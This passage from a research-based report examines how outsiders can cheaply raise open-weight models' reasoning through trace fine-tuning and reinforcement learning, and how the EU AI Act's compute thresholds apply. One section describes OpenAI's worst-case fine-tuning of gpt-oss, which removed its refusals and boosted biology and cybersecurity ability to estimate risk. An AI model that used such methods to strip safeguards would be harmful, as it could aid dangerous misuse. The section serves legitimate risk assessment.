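Training on more traces did not improve results on the extremely hard problems. R1, which wrote the traces, did only slightly better on these problems, so the models trained on them may have inherited its weaknesses. On one problem about colourings of a rotated octagon, R1 repeatedly tried a complicated general formula when counting case by case would have been simpler. STILL-3, a model that can run Python code, averaged 25% on this tier. Outsiders can add tools as well as traces to a released model, and a developer who tests the model without tools will miss their effect.

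Guha and colleagues also found gains well beyond a thousand examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100,000 examples from their third dataset, then on all 1.2 million. Its score rose from 54.3% to 69.0% on AIME 2024 and from 41.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, but by only a point on MATH500. The claim that a few examples are enough looks much more plausible on a test where the model already scores near the maximum.

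### Small datasets and later reinforcement learning

A small dataset might still be enough if reinforcement learning could make up the difference afterwards. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with up to 889,000 R1 traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, applied reinforcement learning to saved versions of it, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each run. The level at which the curve flattens out is their estimate of the ceiling, the score the model would reach with unlimited reinforcement learning. They define the model's plasticity as

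plasticity = ceiling − score after fine-tuning

so a model with high plasticity still has a lot to gain from reinforcement learning.

They repeated the main comparisons on Llama-3.2-3B, but for that model they report the best score reached within 200 steps of reinforcement learning instead of an estimated ceiling. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the Qwen ceilings are averages over several saved versions.

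| Fine-tuning traces | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, estimated ceiling | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-3B, best after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (from s1.1) | 74.1 | 76.8 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 of mixed difficulty | 74.8 | 78.2 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| 889,000 | 77.3 | 82.3 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

Ding and colleagues' claim to refute "less is more" when reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning is too strong for Qwen. A thousand traces brought the model within about 3 points of the score it reached with 889,000, using about a three-hundredth of the computing. The gap between the two ceilings is larger, at 5.5 points, but the ceilings are extrapolated. The tests may also understate the benefit of more data, since 1,317 of the 2,157 problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

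The study also gives clearer evidence for the value of data. Reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning levelled off at an estimated 74.3, so the largest dataset took Qwen about 8 points beyond what it could apparently reach by learning from its own attempts. Too much repetition can undo the benefit. When the team kept fine-tuning on 102,000 easy traces long after the model had stopped improving on held-out traces, the model lost nearly all its plasticity.

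### Adding ability to a weaker model

The Llama results are the best evidence that outsiders can add ability. Reinforcement learning alone raised Llama-3.2-3B only from 2.1 to 3.0. Such low scores partly reflect answers in the wrong form, but training on a thousand traces should have been enough to fix that, and it raised the score only to 24.2. The further rise to 67.7 must come from something that a small dataset couldn't supply or bring out.

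A larger Llama shows the same pattern on harder problems. Neither the LIMO examples nor a short run of reinforcement learning had raised Llama-3.1-8B above 3% on AIME 2024. When Guha and colleagues fine-tuned the instruct version on 100,000 of their traces, its score rose from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 0.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. Llama can't have seen the 2025 exam in pretraining because the exam is newer than the model.

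None of these teams sampled the Llama models thousands of times before reasoning training, so they can't rule out that the models already had a small chance of producing correct solutions. But a test with LIMO or a short reinforcement-learning run would have suggested that Llama-3.1-8B was a poor candidate for cheap reasoning training. Even with 100,000 traces, it scored below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached 54.3% on AIME 2024 with the same data.

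This kind of addition costs more than s1 but is still cheap. At the average length measured by Guha and colleagues, 100,000 traces contain about 1.2 billion tokens, roughly 250 times as many as s1's dataset. If training were as efficient as s1's, five passes through these traces with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 430 GPU-hours, about the same as all the s1 team's published runs combined. Outsiders can use the traces that Guha and colleagues have published, but to create new ones they would also have to pay for the teacher model to generate 1.2 billion tokens.

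### Fine-tuning gpt-oss before release

In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, OpenAI tested what capabilities outsiders could add. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these refusal rates apply only to the published version, which outsiders can retrain. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an outsider with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

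The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. On OpenAI's tests, it generally scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

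OpenAI's test was much more demanding than running s1's recipe. It covered the fields that worried OpenAI most and used the company's best training methods, which many outsiders don't have. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models and so underestimated them.

The main weakness of OpenAI's gpt-oss test is that it can't account for methods developed later. A new teacher model raised s1's score considerably within a week, and the gpt-oss weights will remain available for years. OpenAI was also testing its own product, though the SecureBio results provide some outside confirmation.

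*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, both published in the second half of 2026, cite the study. So researchers working on the risks of open models know of the approach, but the citations don't show that other developers have adopted it.

### Who is responsible for the modified model?

Under the European Union's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model can take on the duties of a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³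 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

Cheap reasoning training uses far less compute than even the lowest of these thresholds, a third of 10²³ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For s1, with 32 billion parameters, 4.7 million tokens and five passes, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/7,000 of the threshold. The longest fine-tuning run by Ding and colleagues, on 889,000 traces, used about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1/24 of the threshold.

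The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. That is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its capabilities change. In the re-test by Sun and colleagues, s1.1 scored nearly four times as high on AIME as its starting model, yet its developers would have no obligations as providers under this rule.

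Any duty to assess what outsiders could add therefore falls on the original developer. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks only if their model has systemic risk. It presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the same rule of thumb, a 32-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach that level, and Olmo 3's pretraining used at most 5.9 trillion. So neither the developer of a model this size nor the person who fine-tunes it would normally have to assess systemic risks. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

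The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

### Can the same jump happen again?

Many open models now come with reasoning training. Hariri and colleagues list several, including Alibaba's Qwen3, which has a "thinking" mode; Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, trained on selected reasoning traces; and OpenAI's gpt-oss, trained with reinforcement learning. The developers of these models have already done much of what s1 and TinyZero did. Another thousand traces from a teacher of similar ability are unlikely to make such a model much better at mathematics.

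Wallace and colleagues reasoned in the same way about gpt-oss. Because it had already had extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, they expected further training to improve it in particular fields but not to change its general ability dramatically. They also briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity and found that it did very little.

A model that already reasons can still have room to improve, especially if its developer stopped early. DeepSeek made its distilled 7-billion-parameter model by supervised fine-tuning alone. Other teams then trained it further with reinforcement learning to make AceReason and Skywork-OR1. Guha and colleagues tested all three models. The original averaged 42.9% over 12 tests, AceReason 52.9% and Skywork-OR1 51.6%. On AIME 2025, the original scored 38.0%, AceReason 50.7% and Skywork-OR1 47.3%. Both later projects were bigger than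 Tina's $9 run. AceReason used 57,000 training examples and Skywork-OR1 used 119,000.

Outsiders can also overtake the developer by fine-tuning an older model on better data. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their 1.2 million examples to make OpenThinker3-7B, which averaged 55.3% on the same 12 tests. That was 12 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled model, released only about five months earlier.

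Evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues improved a newer distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but its starting scores were suspiciously low.

Large gains are more likely in fields that the developer's own reasoning training didn't cover. OpenThinker3-7B improved from 16.3% to 51.7% on recent LiveCodeBench programming problems and from 24.6% to 53.7% on GPQA Diamond. The first GPQA score is no better than guessing, so some of the GPQA gain may come from giving answers in a usable form.

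The same model did not improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. Its score on 512 multiple-choice questions went from 12.7% to 10.2%. Long reasoning traces seem to help a model use what it knows, but they are a poor way to teach it facts. An outsider could supply missing knowledge by giving the model a search tool. OpenAI included web browsing when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology, because its earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on such tests. A developer who tests a model only without search could therefore miss much of what outsiders can do with it, even if further reasoning training adds little.
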